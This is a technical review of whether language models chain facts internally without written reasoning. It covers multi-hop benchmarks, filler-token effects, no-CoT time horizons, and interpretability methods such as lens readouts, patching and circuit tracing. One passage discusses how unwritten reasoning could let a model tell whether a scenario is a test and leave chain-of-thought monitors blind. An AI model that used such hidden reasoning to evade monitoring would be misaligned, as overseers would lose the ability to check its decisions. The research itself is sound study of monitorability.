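GPT-4's three-hop score is no better than guessing. Gemini's scores are far above what guessing could achieve. Many of the questions it was given end with the kind of step GPT-4o failed at in SOCRATES, from a year to that year's prizewinner. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the newer result makes it implausible that models cannot chain facts through a year.

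On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Gemini's three-hop score is 57% of its two-hop score. If its score had fallen by the same proportion from three hops to four, it would have answered about 19% of the four-hop questions correctly. The sharper fall suggests a limit on how many facts the model can retrieve in sequence, though the longer questions may be harder in other ways.

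Two related experiments also suggest that models have difficulty when one retrieval depends on the result of an earlier step. In the first, models had to add two numbers from memory, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Leonhard Euler died. A model can look up both at the same time. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89.0% of the time and Opus 4.5 85.7%. In a harder version, the models had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum, which they could not look up until they had the sum. Accuracy fell to 36.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 7.3% for Opus 4.5. The harder version used a slightly different mix of facts, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a drop.

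The prompt in the second experiment included tables of the possible facts for each hop. When the question and tables were repeated, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Matching entries in a table is easier than recalling facts in general, so the results are only roughly comparable. Still, the model could follow several steps in its hidden states when it didn't have to retrieve each fact from its weights. This fits the account that stored facts are often missing from the layers where a later hop needs them.

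A model may answer a question in fewer hops than the question nominally has. For example, Gemini correctly answered a three-hop question asking for the motto of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the atomic number of selenium. Selenium is element 34, Kansas was the 34th state, and its motto is "Ad astra per aspera". An encyclopedia entry could easily mention both "34th state" and the motto, and a model that had stored that connection would need only two hops. It would still have to find the number 34 first.

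The dataset also draws on a small number of subjects, mainly elements, ages at death, US states, and film and Nobel prizes. Scores depend on which facts it includes. On a subset of two-hop questions chosen for familiar facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. The headline figure therefore doesn't show how often Gemini can combine two facts in general.

A model may also reason in text that its provider doesn't show. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so the tester wrote the start of its reply, limited the output to 20 tokens, and counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong. The tester estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the scores. The failure on four-hop questions supports this estimate, because a model writing out hidden steps should have answered many of them correctly.

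### Filler tokens and repeated questions

The scores in the table for Gemini and Opus 4 come from prompts that added filler, or irrelevant text, after the question. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 300. It raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Opus 4 rose from 17% to 31% on two hops and from 5% to 7% on three. Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

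Filler gives each layer more positions at which to work on the question, though it doesn't add layers. The model can then combine the results from these positions through attention. Repetition has a clearer advantage, because every word in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first.

The gains from filler tokens count against the idea that the answers come from single stored links, since a direct lookup shouldn't need 300 irrelevant tokens. They aren't conclusive, because extra positions might also help a model recall an obscure single fact. But they show that a low score without filler can underestimate what a model can do in its hidden states.

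### Longer chains in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and a researcher compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 newly written prompts. The researcher told each model to answer immediately, and ran most prompts 20 times and a few 50 times, for 540 samples per model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. The researcher roughly estimated that Astra could handle four or five hops, including one or more fairly rare facts, while Sol could handle two or three.

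Four of the prompts use the same chain of facts, with progressively earlier starting points. The longest starts with Albert Einstein, who was born in Ulm. The longest river through Ulm is the Danube, and the national capital farthest downstream on it is Belgrade, whose airport is named after the inventor Nikola Tesla. The answer is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname, which is boron, element 5. The shorter versions start at Ulm, the Danube or Belgrade.

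| Starting point | Steps to the answer | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The answer to all four versions is boron, so if Astra had a habit of answering "boron" to questions about letters and elements, it should have done about equally well on each. A partial shortcut might skip the geography, because the words "inventor" and "international airport" might suggest Tesla by themselves. But those words appear in every version, so a model that relied on them would have had little trouble with the longer ones. Separate stored links from each starting point could produce any pattern of scores, but it's hard to see what text would have taught a model to link Ulm with boron.

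Accuracy should fall if Astra is chaining facts, since each added step is another chance to fail. The drop from 70% to 62% could easily be chance, but the drop from 62% to 20% is too large for that, even with only 20 samples for the longest version. The fact added in that version, that Einstein was born in Ulm, is probably one of the best known in the chain. If the main risk were failing to recall an individual fact, adding it should have lowered accuracy very little. Astra may instead have run out of room for another retrieval, or the longer sentence may have been harder to interpret.

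The 20% score is weak evidence by itself, because most surnames have between four and nine letters and a model that guessed a plausible length would sometimes name boron. The stronger evidence for chaining is the high scores on the shorter versions together with the decline. This evidence concerns only whether Astra had stored a link from Belgrade all the way to the final answer. The connection between Belgrade and Tesla is an ordinary stored fact, which Astra presumably recalled directly.

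Extra steps didn't always reduce accuracy. Another prompt asks for the best-known physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the main ingredient of sake (rice, so Richard Feynman). Astra scored 100% and Sol 0%. In a longer version that describes Japan only by its flag and sake only as the national drink, Astra again scored 100%, against 5% for Sol. These two results are less persuasive than the Belgrade series because Feynman is a natural guess for a question about a famous physicist, though Sol's failures suggest that models don't always make that guess.

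OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any sample, but outsiders cannot check this directly. The failures provide some independent support, since Astra missed many of the longest questions, which it should have found easy with written steps, and neither model ever solved a short cipher. The prompts were also new, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the questions in training. But one person wrote all 24, and the published examples are the ones the researcher found most instructive, so the gap could be quite different on a representative set of questions.

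The researcher suspects that Astra's looped design is part of the explanation, because a second pass through the same layers would give it another chance to retrieve facts stored there.

### How long a task a model can do without writing

Composed questions are part of a wider effort to measure what models can do without a chain of thought. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other subjects. They measured each model's time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.5, released in 2026, had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Extrapolating this trend, they project horizons of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25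 minutes by 2030.

Astra seems to have reached the 2030 figure already. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

A broader estimate was difficult to make because *Think Fast*, the suite of tests behind the three-minute figure, had become too easy for Astra, which scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that a curve fitted to the actual short-answer results put the horizon at 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes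 to an hour. One commenter objected that the upper end of the range comes from the assumption, and preferred to conclude only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes.

The same tests included a lookup task with up to ten hops. Astra answered every question correctly, while GPT-5.5 had answered 63%. Astra did much worse on the six-step chain from Einstein's birth city, so difficulty can't depend only on the number of hops. The lookup task probably requires less recall of stored facts. Filler still helped on some tasks, and 500 counting tokens raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points.

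Time horizons don't reliably show whether a model answers a composed question through latent multi-step reasoning or by recalling a memorised fact. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks test factual recall, so a longer horizon can partly reflect better memory. Most of the tasks also have no bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links two facts, for a model to skip.

The results also matter for monitoring AI systems by reading their chain of thought. Ward and colleagues think that reasoning that would take a human three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a scenario is a test, but probably not for complex long-term plans to gain power. OpenAI describes Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning as a concern, since it leaves monitors with little except the model's actions. The company has no current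 plans to offer a version with reasoning switched off. Memorised answers inflate estimates of this ability, but tests on short prompts can underestimate it, because a model working on a long task usually has plenty of other text in its context that could serve as filler.

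## Looking for the intermediate answer in hidden states

Researchers who have a model's weights can check whether the bridge entity appears in its hidden states while it answers a composed question. For the Eiffel Tower question, they look for "France" before "Paris" appears. The usual method is the logit lens, which turns a hidden state from any layer into a ranked list of words.

### How the logit lens works

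The logit lens applies the model's output matrix, $W_U$, to a hidden state from an earlier layer, as though the remaining layers did not exist. For the hidden state $x_i^l$ of token $i$ after layer $l$, it gives (leaving out a rescaling step)

$$p_i^{l} = \text{softmax}(W_U\, x_i^{l})$$

where softmax converts scores into probabilities. The lens gives readable results, as Chughtai and colleagues explain, because the hidden state is a running sum of what each layer has added, and the step from hidden state to scores is nearly linear. Anything an early block has added in the direction of "France" therefore already counts towards the score for "France".

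Suppose a hidden state has two entries and the vocabulary has two words, "France" with the output vector $(1, 0)$ and "Paris" with $(0, 1)$. Halfway through the model, the hidden state is $(2, 1)$. The scores are therefore 2 and 1, which the lens converts to 73% for "France" and 27% for "Paris". Later blocks add $(0, 3)$, which changes the hidden state to $(2, 4)$ and raises "Paris" to 88%. The model outputs "Paris", but the lens shows that "France" was ahead at the halfway point.

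Every token has its own hidden states, so researchers have to choose where to look. Most look at the end of the first entity's name ("Tower"), the end of the question, or both. The lens scores single tokens, so when a name spans several tokens, they usually check only the first.

If "France" appears in the middle layers and "Paris" takes over later, the model may be chaining the two facts. If "France" never appears, the model may have stored the answer. A small model that Zhang and colleagues trained on two-hop questions clearly shows the first pattern. At the word for the first relation, the bridge entity had a high probability by layer 5, which they describe as the transition between the two hops. The results are less clear for models trained on ordinary text.

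### Sorting questions by the words at the first name

Yang, Sun and colleagues, who contrasted Machu Picchu with the Eiffel Tower, tried to turn this idea into a test that can sort questions automatically. They first needed questions with known labels. For each of eight open models they assembled a pool of two-hop questions and sorted it with a series of filters. These are the results for LLaMA 2 7B, an older model from Meta:

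| Set | What put a question there | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | The model lost the answer when synonyms replaced some of the words | 132 |
| Shortcut | The model still answered with the first entity masked | 728 |
| Shortcut | The model still answered with the relations masked | 1,018 |
| Latent | No shortcut found, the model knew both facts, and its written reasoning went through the bridge entity | 328 |
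| Neither | Everything else | 2,522 |

The shortcut set contains 1,878 of the 4,728 questions in the pool. The model answered 728 questions in the set without the first entity, by guessing from the relation words, so more than a third of the set doesn't involve a stored link from the first entity to the answer.

Yang, Sun and colleagues then looked at the hidden state at the end of the first entity's name. They chose this position because the answer's probability fell by up to 40–50% when they prevented the last token from attending to the name. A hidden state can contain a lot about France without ranking the word "France" highly, so they used a looser measure called the attribute rate. They took the 1,000 words that the logit lens ranked highest and counted how many also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about a given entity, ignoring common words and word fragments. If $T$ is the set of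 1,000 words and $A_t$ is the set of words from paragraphs about entity $t$, then

$$\text{AR}(t) = \frac{|T \cap A_t|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{ARR} = \log \frac{\text{AR}(\text{bridge})}{\text{AR}(\text{answer})}$$

The attribute rate ratio (ARR) is positive when the hidden state favours words about the bridge entity over words about the answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues classify a question as latent reasoning if the ARR is positive and as a shortcut otherwise.

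If the Machu Picchu question had the average values for LLaMA 2 7B's latent set, 580 of the 1,000 words would occur in paragraphs about Peru and 380 in paragraphs about Spanish. With natural logarithms, the log ratio is $\log(0.58/0.38) = 0.42$, so the question counts as latent reasoning. The averages for the shortcut set are 5% for the bridge entity and 35% for the answer, which gives $\log(0.05/0.35) = -1.95$. The answer's percentage is similar in both sets, so nearly all of the difference comes from the bridge entity.

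For LLaMA 2 7B, the ratio matched the label on 90.3% of shortcut questions and 87.8% of latent ones. Across the eight models, the match rate ranged from 86% to 92%. This is much better than chance, but the shortcut set is so much larger than the latent set that calling every question a shortcut would already match 85% of LLaMA 2 7B's labels. The ratio marks about 470 questions as latent, and about 180 of these come from the shortcut set. A positive ratio on a single question is therefore only modest evidence that the model chained the facts.

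### What the labels can support

The bigger problem is that nobody knows which route the model took on any of these questions. Filters assign the labels, and they may also create the difference that the ratio detects. A question could enter the latent set only if the model knew the first fact and mentioned the bridge entity when it reasoned in writing, but the shortcut set had no such requirement. The ratio might therefore detect whether a model knows that Machu Picchu is in Peru, rather than whether it uses Peru to reach the answer. Comparing the latent set with shortcut questions whose first fact the model also knows would help to separate these two possibilities.

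The latent sets are also small, with 543 questions for LLaMA 2 13B and only 87 for Pythia 6.9B. Yang, Sun and colleagues attribute the small sizes to the many shortcuts that models pick up in training. They are inconsistent even about their main example. The paper opens with the Eiffel Tower question as a shortcut, but an appendix presents it as a reasoning path through France that fine-tuning can turn into a shortcut.

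Three further experiments depend less on the labels. In one, Yang, Sun and colleagues converted the hidden state at the name into word scores, lowered the scores of words related to the bridge entity but not to the first entity, and slightly raised the scores of some words related to the first entity. They then converted the scores back into a hidden state and let the model continue. The probability of the right answer fell substantially, though less in the 13B model than in the 7B one. This suggests that the model uses something in the bridge-related part of the hidden state. However, they report the result only for the latent set, so it's unclear whether the probability would have fallen as much for shortcut questions. Some of the words whose scores they lowered could also be related to the answer.

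In another experiment, they deliberately created shortcuts by fine-tuning the models on text that put the answer directly after the question, so that the first entity and the answer appeared together more often. On LLaMA 2 7B's latent questions, the attribute rate of the bridge entity fell from 58% to 27%, while the answer's went from 38% to 37%. The ratio fell from 0.42 to $-0.32$, which moves the average question to the shortcut side. Training on a direct link therefore seems to weaken the trace of the bridge entity. This is probably the best support for the ratio, because the researchers knew what they had added to the training text, but it doesn't establish that the model had stopped using the bridge entity.

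Finally, they gave the models questions together with a false version of the first fact. A model that relies on the bridge entity should be easier to mislead. For LLaMA 2 7B, the ratio was positive on 46% of the questions where the false fact changed a correct answer, compared with 23% of those where it didn't. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the figures were 59% and 15%. The differences are in the predicted direction, but much smaller than one would expect from 90% accuracy.

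### Tasks with and without a readable intermediate answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer across many tasks, without sorting questions beforehand, and asked what distinguished the tasks where it appeared. Their prompts gave Llama 3 3B ten solved examples and then a new item to complete. In one task, each example was a song title followed by the singer's year of birth. The prompts never mentioned a singer, because wording that spells out the hops might push the model towards chaining. The researchers also excluded landmarks in capital cities, such as the Eiffel Tower.

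Khandelwal and Pavlick scored each question by the reciprocal rank of the intermediate answer (1 divided by its position in the logit lens's list), taking the best value from any layer. Among questions where the model got both hops and the composed answer right, 82% scored either at least 0.5 (first or second place) or below 0.1 (lower than tenth place). In four other models, the figure was between 77% and 85%. They conclude that models have a compositional mechanism, which computes the intermediate answer, and a direct one, which shows no sign of it.

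The scale exaggerates this split. Only ranks 3 to 10 fall between the two cut-offs, and the vocabulary has many thousands of words, so almost any set of ranks would cluster at the two ends. The differences between tasks are more convincing. The contrast described earlier, between translating a word's opposite and giving a film director's birth year, held for nearly every question in the two tasks. Scores were spread fairly evenly on the task of adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

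The direct mechanism dominates on the tasks mentioned earlier, where one fixed vector brings every input close to its answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted the vector on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. In Llama 3 3B, tasks with a better fit had a weaker intermediate signal ($r^2 = 0.65$), and the relationship was about as strong in the other models they tested (average $r^2 = 0.66$). They suggest that models compute well-fitted compositions as single operations and chain hops only for the others. However, the relationship in Llama 3 3B was weaker ($r^2 = 0.30$) when they read the hidden states with a different method.

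Some of the contrast may come from checking only first tokens. The first token of "Martin Scorsese" is at best "Martin", and a model could represent the director without favouring that word. Llama 3 also splits "1942" into "194" and "2", so the fixed vector only has to point towards the right decade, which a film's era might be enough to suggest. Failing to read the director from the hidden states is therefore weaker evidence of a direct route than successfully reading a word's opposite is of a compositional one.

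### Answers that become readable before the bridge entity

Chaining should also leave its traces in a particular order, with the bridge entity becoming readable before anything that depends on it. Liu and colleagues tested this on questions with two to four hops that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. They used a method called Patchscopes, which copies a hidden state into a second prompt where the model is describing a series of named things. The model then describes whatever the hidden state contains, and the researchers check its description for the entities in the chain. For Llama 3 8B, they compared the first bridge entity at the end of the first name with the final answer at the end of the question:

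| Hops | Earliest layer for the first bridge entity (average) | Earliest layer for the final answer (average) | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. On average it appears only with four hops, but the last column shows that it is common on individual questions even with two hops. A model that had to find each entity before the next would not produce this inversion.

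These figures have limitations. The last column covers only questions where both entities were readable at some point, which is fewer than half of the two-hop and four-hop questions. Patchscopes can also produce nearly random text from early layers, and such text often mentions countries and cities. Because the measure records the earliest match, a single chance mention can set the recorded layer. When Liu and colleagues filtered out the least relevant descriptions, they still found the inversion with four hops, but the average gap shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8. GPT-J's averages don't show the inversion in the same comparison. On its 42 four-hop questions, the first bridge entity was readable at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5.

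Their explanation, as mentioned earlier, is that early feed-forward blocks recall many related facts and later attention selects from them. The recall happens at every token. At the end of the question, the hidden state already reflects much of the wording, so these blocks can bring up plausible final answers before the model has worked through the chain. Liu and colleagues write the result as a sum over routes:

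$$P(\text{answer}) \approx P(\text{chain})\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{chain}) + P(\text{direct})\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{direct}) + \dots$$

Here a shortcut means that the early guess largely decides the answer. Liu and colleagues disturbed individual hidden states to see which ones mattered, but they didn't measure the terms of this sum. In GPT-J, early layers at the end of the question mattered more than the first entity's name, and increasingly so with more hops. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, they mattered much less than the name. So Llama 3 8B, which has the clearest inversion, seems to depend less on the early guess. If an answer becomes readable early, the model didn't necessarily retrieve it from a stored link or use it.

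### A readable bridge entity that the model doesn't use

A bridge entity can be readable simply because the model recalls it whenever the name appears. Chughtai and colleagues studied this for single facts with a method related to the logit lens. The final hidden state is a sum, so (again ignoring rescaling) the score of a word $w$ is also a sum:

$$\text{score}(w) = \sum_c u_w \cdot c$$

where $u_w$ is the word's output vector and each $c$ is what one attention head or feed-forward block has added. This lets researchers see which parts of the model raised the score of "France" or "Paris", and by how much.

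Some attention heads retrieve facts about the subject even when the relation makes them irrelevant. Other heads, which Chughtai and colleagues call mixed heads, use both the subject and the relation and promote the right answer more strongly. Feed-forward blocks also contribute at the end of the prompt, partly by raising the scores of many answers of the right type at once, such as all countries.

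If composed questions work the same way, "France" could be readable even in a question about the Eiffel Tower's height, and the model could answer the question about the capital without using it. A useful control would be to put the same name in a question that doesn't need the bridge entity. If the bridge entity is just as readable there, finding it in the composed question is little evidence of chaining.

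In a similar check, Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the intermediate signal was clearer overall when the model was right than when it was wrong. When they separated the tasks, however, the intermediate answer was often clearly readable even when the model was wrong. They think the overall difference probably came from an uneven mix of tasks.

A strong bridge entity can even cause a wrong answer. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) tested LLaMA 2 7B on questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the bridge entity is Maria and the answer is Leopold. Among 568 chains of three people, the model ranked the right answer first in 52.3% of cases and the bridge entity first in 42.4%. In the remaining 5.3%, it skipped the first relation and gave, for example, Mozart's own spouse.

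To find out why, they traced the scores with a method they call logit flow. It works on individual neurons, in attention as well as in feed-forward blocks. The importance of a neuron's output $v$ is how much it raises the log probability of the model's final prediction $s$ when added to the hidden state $h$:

$$\text{Imp}(v) = \log p(s \mid h + v) - \log p(s \mid h)$$

Early neurons rarely raise the prediction directly, so the method also measures how strongly early feed-forward neurons activate the 300 most important attention neurons.

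Yu and colleagues found four stages in recalling a single fact. At the entity's name, feed-forward neurons add information about the entity and attention neurons then extract some of it. The hidden state at "Mozart" is the same whether the next word is "mother" or "father", so it has to support both answers, Maria and Leopold. At the relation and the end of the prompt, deeper feed-forward neurons combine this information with the relation, and attention and feed-forward neurons together produce the answer.

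In the composed question, the hidden state at "mother" is the same as it would be in "Mozart's mother is", so its upper layers are set up to predict "Maria". The model relied more on this position when it was wrong than when it was right. The information reached the end of the question at about layer 28 of 32, which left only a few layers to look up Maria's spouse, and it also directly raised the score of "Maria". A logit lens at "mother" would show a strong bridge entity in exactly the cases where the chain fails. A correct answer of "Leopold" isn't clear evidence of chaining either, because the model may have stored "Mozart's father is Leopold" as a single fact.

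A bridge entity may also be readable from the hidden states but in a form the second hop can't use, which also happens in looped transformers. To find out whether the model uses a readable bridge entity, researchers have to change its representation, as in activation patching, and see whether the answer changes.

### A bridge entity that the lens misses

The logit lens assumes that a direction in the hidden state means the same thing in every layer. But the output matrix is trained to decode the last layer, and earlier layers may represent "France" in a direction that the matrix doesn't translate into "France". *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows a sample passage on which the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo, an older open model. A lens with a trained correction for each layer produced interpretable output earlier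 than that.

The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in 2026, calculates the correction instead of training it to match the model's predictions. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the hidden state affects the final hidden states at the same token and later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix $J_l$, and the lens becomes

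$$p_i^{l} = \text{softmax}(W_U\, J_l\, x_i^{l})$$

again without the rescaling. The averaging is meant to pick out words that the model is generally disposed to produce because of what the hidden state contains, even if it won't produce them in this prompt. That suits a bridge entity, which the model may use without ever writing it. The method still reads only single tokens in its basic form, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

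The R-lens modifies the Jacobian lens by changing how the calculation passes back through the layers, so that fewer errors build up. *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* includes a test question about the capital of the country where sushi originated. At the word "sushi", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens didn't show it until layer 14. A researcher using only the Jacobian lens could have concluded that the model found the country twelve layers later than it did, and so misjudged whether enough layers remained for a second hop.

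The researchers also tested whether the directions they had found affected the answers, by removing the bridge entity's direction from the hidden states just before the end of the prompt on 30 two-hop questions. In nearly all the models they tested, accuracy fell much further when they removed the R-lens's direction than when they removed the one from the Jacobian lens or the logit lens. So the logit lens can miss a form of the bridge entity that the model relies on, and if it doesn't show "France", that is weak evidence that the model went straight to "Paris".

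More sensitive lenses make it easier to mistake a recalled association for a step in the model's reasoning. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at about layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th. But a model may recall Italy whenever "Verona" appears, even when the question has nothing to do with the country.

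## Replacing hidden states and tracing circuits

To test whether a model uses a readable bridge entity, researchers can replace France with Italy in its hidden states and see whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". If the model links the Eiffel Tower directly to Paris, the replacement should make little difference.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching usually involves two prompts. Researchers first run the model on a question about the Colosseum and save the hidden state of one token at one layer. They then run it on the same question about the Eiffel Tower, overwrite the hidden state at the matching token and layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers continue as usual. One measure of the effect is

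$$\log p(\text{Rome} \mid \text{patched run}) - \log p(\text{Rome} \mid \text{normal run})$$

The two runs differ only in the replaced vector, so any change in the answer comes from that vector. Reading a hidden state can't show that it affects the answer. Meng and colleagues used a form of hidden-state replacement called causal tracing to locate single facts, restoring hidden states after damaging a name.

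The hidden state at the end of "Colosseum" represents both the Colosseum and Italy, so a model with a stored link from the Colosseum to Rome would also answer "Rome" after the patch, without using Italy. A better test changes only the part of the hidden state that represents the country.

*MicroLens* (2026) describes such a test on Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the token "Dallas", the Jacobian lens showed "Texas" from layer 7, and swapping Texas for California there changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. By layer 25, "Texas" was also readable at the last token, but the same swap there did not change the answer. The model answered 25 of 46 such questions about US cities correctly. In most of its errors, it gave the state instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa.

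### An early test on Llama 2

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (February 2024), Yang and colleagues tested both hops in three sizes of Llama 2, using 45,595 prompts of 52 types. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula.

For the first hop, they used the logit lens to measure how strongly the hidden state at the end of the description favoured "Stevie". They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist", and measured it again. If the model identifies the singer, the original wording should score higher than the altered one, which would happen half the time by chance.

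For the second hop, they calculated what would happen if they nudged that hidden state $x$ in the direction that most increases the score for the bridge entity:

$$\hat{x}(\alpha) = x + \alpha\, \nabla_x \text{EntRec}(x)$$

Here EntRec is the log probability of the bridge entity's first token and $\alpha$ is the size of the nudge. If the model uses Stevie Wonder to find the mother, a small nudge should make its output more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Again, chance would give 50%. These are the results at the best layer:

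| Share of prompts with the expected effect | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with a different song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, compared with a different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The first hop became clearer in larger models, but the second did not. Both effects appeared in roughly 40% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance.

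The averages hide large differences between question types. Yang and colleagues report strong evidence of the full pathway for up to 23% of the types. They say that the models used it in more than 80% of those prompts, but their criterion for the two hops together was 64% (80% × 80%). One of the strongest types asks for the president of the country with a given national anthem. In the largest model, the first-hop effect appeared in all of these prompts and the second-hop effect in 82%. The bridge entity is a country, as it was in the questions that models answered best in SOCRATES.

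The test measures how often the output moves in the right direction, not how far, so the results are evidence that the pathway exists but not that it usually determines the answer. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction. They also think they may have underestimated the pathway, because they looked at one layer at a time and the model may retrieve the same information in several places. Recent models can answer many more composed questions, so the flat trend in the second hop is now mostly of historical interest.

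### Feeding late hidden states back into early layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues proposed that second hops often fail because the later layers lack the necessary fact. They studied six models from the Llama and Pythia families and first tried to remove shortcuts. For example, they dropped the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" if a model completed "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono".

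They then used Patchscopes to look for each step. In 41–78% of questions, they found the bridge entity at the end of the first name mentioned, mostly in early layers. The final answer tended to appear in later layers, at the last token. To test whether information moved between these tokens, they stopped the last token from attending to the name for seven layers at a time. Blocking this attention in the middle layers often changed the answer. In the small model that Zhang and colleagues trained, the final answer's probability likewise began to rise after the transition at layer 5.

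Feed-forward blocks seem to matter for the second hop. On questions that Llama 2 13B answered correctly, the top word in a feed-forward block's output at the last token was the predicted word in 69% of cases, compared with 29% for attention. Feed-forward blocks were ahead in all six models. For single facts in GPT-2, Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that attention was ahead. The comparison is only a loose one because the models differ, but it is consistent with a second lookup in the later feed-forward blocks.

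If the later layers don't store the second fact, passing the hidden state through earlier layers again should help. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They saved a token's hidden state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the saved state at the same token in an earlier layer. Suppose a model has identified John Lennon by layer 20 but stores his spouse only in layer 10. Copying the layer 20 state back to layer 9 lets layer 10 retrieve Yoko Ono.

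They applied the method to questions that each model got wrong despite knowing both facts. In 32–66% of these cases, depending on the model and the token, patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. The highest rate, 66%, came from patching Pythia 6.9B at the end of the first name in the question. For Llama 3 70B, the strongest model, the rates were 57% at the name and 58% at the last token.

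A rescue means that the model's weights contained enough information to answer, but the normal order of the layers prevented the model from using it. In Llama 2 13B, rescues at the last token were more common when the state was copied from an upper layer into a low one, as the storage explanation predicts. Rescues at the first name were more common when the state came from a fairly low layer, which Biran and colleagues interpret as giving the model a better chance to complete the first hop. So some rescues probably have nothing to do with a missing second fact.

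The success criterion is also generous, because a question counts as rescued if any pair of layers works. A 40-layer model has 780 pairs, so if each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the right answer by luck, 54% of failures would count as rescued. Neighbouring layers aren't independent, so luck would account for less than this, and it wouldn't explain why successes cluster at particular depths. Still, a comparison with random replacements would make the figures easier to interpret. Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose. Back-patching also provides little evidence about the questions a model already answers correctly, which are the ones a memorised shortcut could explain.

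### The route from Dallas to Austin

Patching a whole hidden state changes many things at once. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method for tracing smaller parts of the computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024.

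A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the feed-forward blocks, made of up to 30 million features. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one. They trained the substitute to reproduce the original blocks' outputs with few features active at a time. Many of the features respond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas.

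For each prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed at those of the original model, so that attention still moves information between the same tokens. They also add error terms that make up any difference between the features' output and that of the original blocks. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. Between features, it is linear, so the input to a feature $t$ is a sum:

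$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier feature, or of another source such as an error term, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Each term is one edge in an attribution graph. The researchers remove the weakest nodes and edges and group related features by hand.

Their opening example is the Dallas prompt that *MicroLens* later reused. In Claude's graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then both raise the score of "Austin". Another edge runs directly from the Dallas features to features that promote "Austin", bypassing the Texas features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning in this example.

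An attribution graph describes the substitute, so they checked it by changing feature activity in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other states' capitals. This doesn't separate the two routes, because both begin at Dallas. They then suppressed the Texas features and inserted features for another place, taken from a similar prompt. The normal probability of "Austin" was 98%. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results for the swaps:

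| Inserted in place of Texas | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

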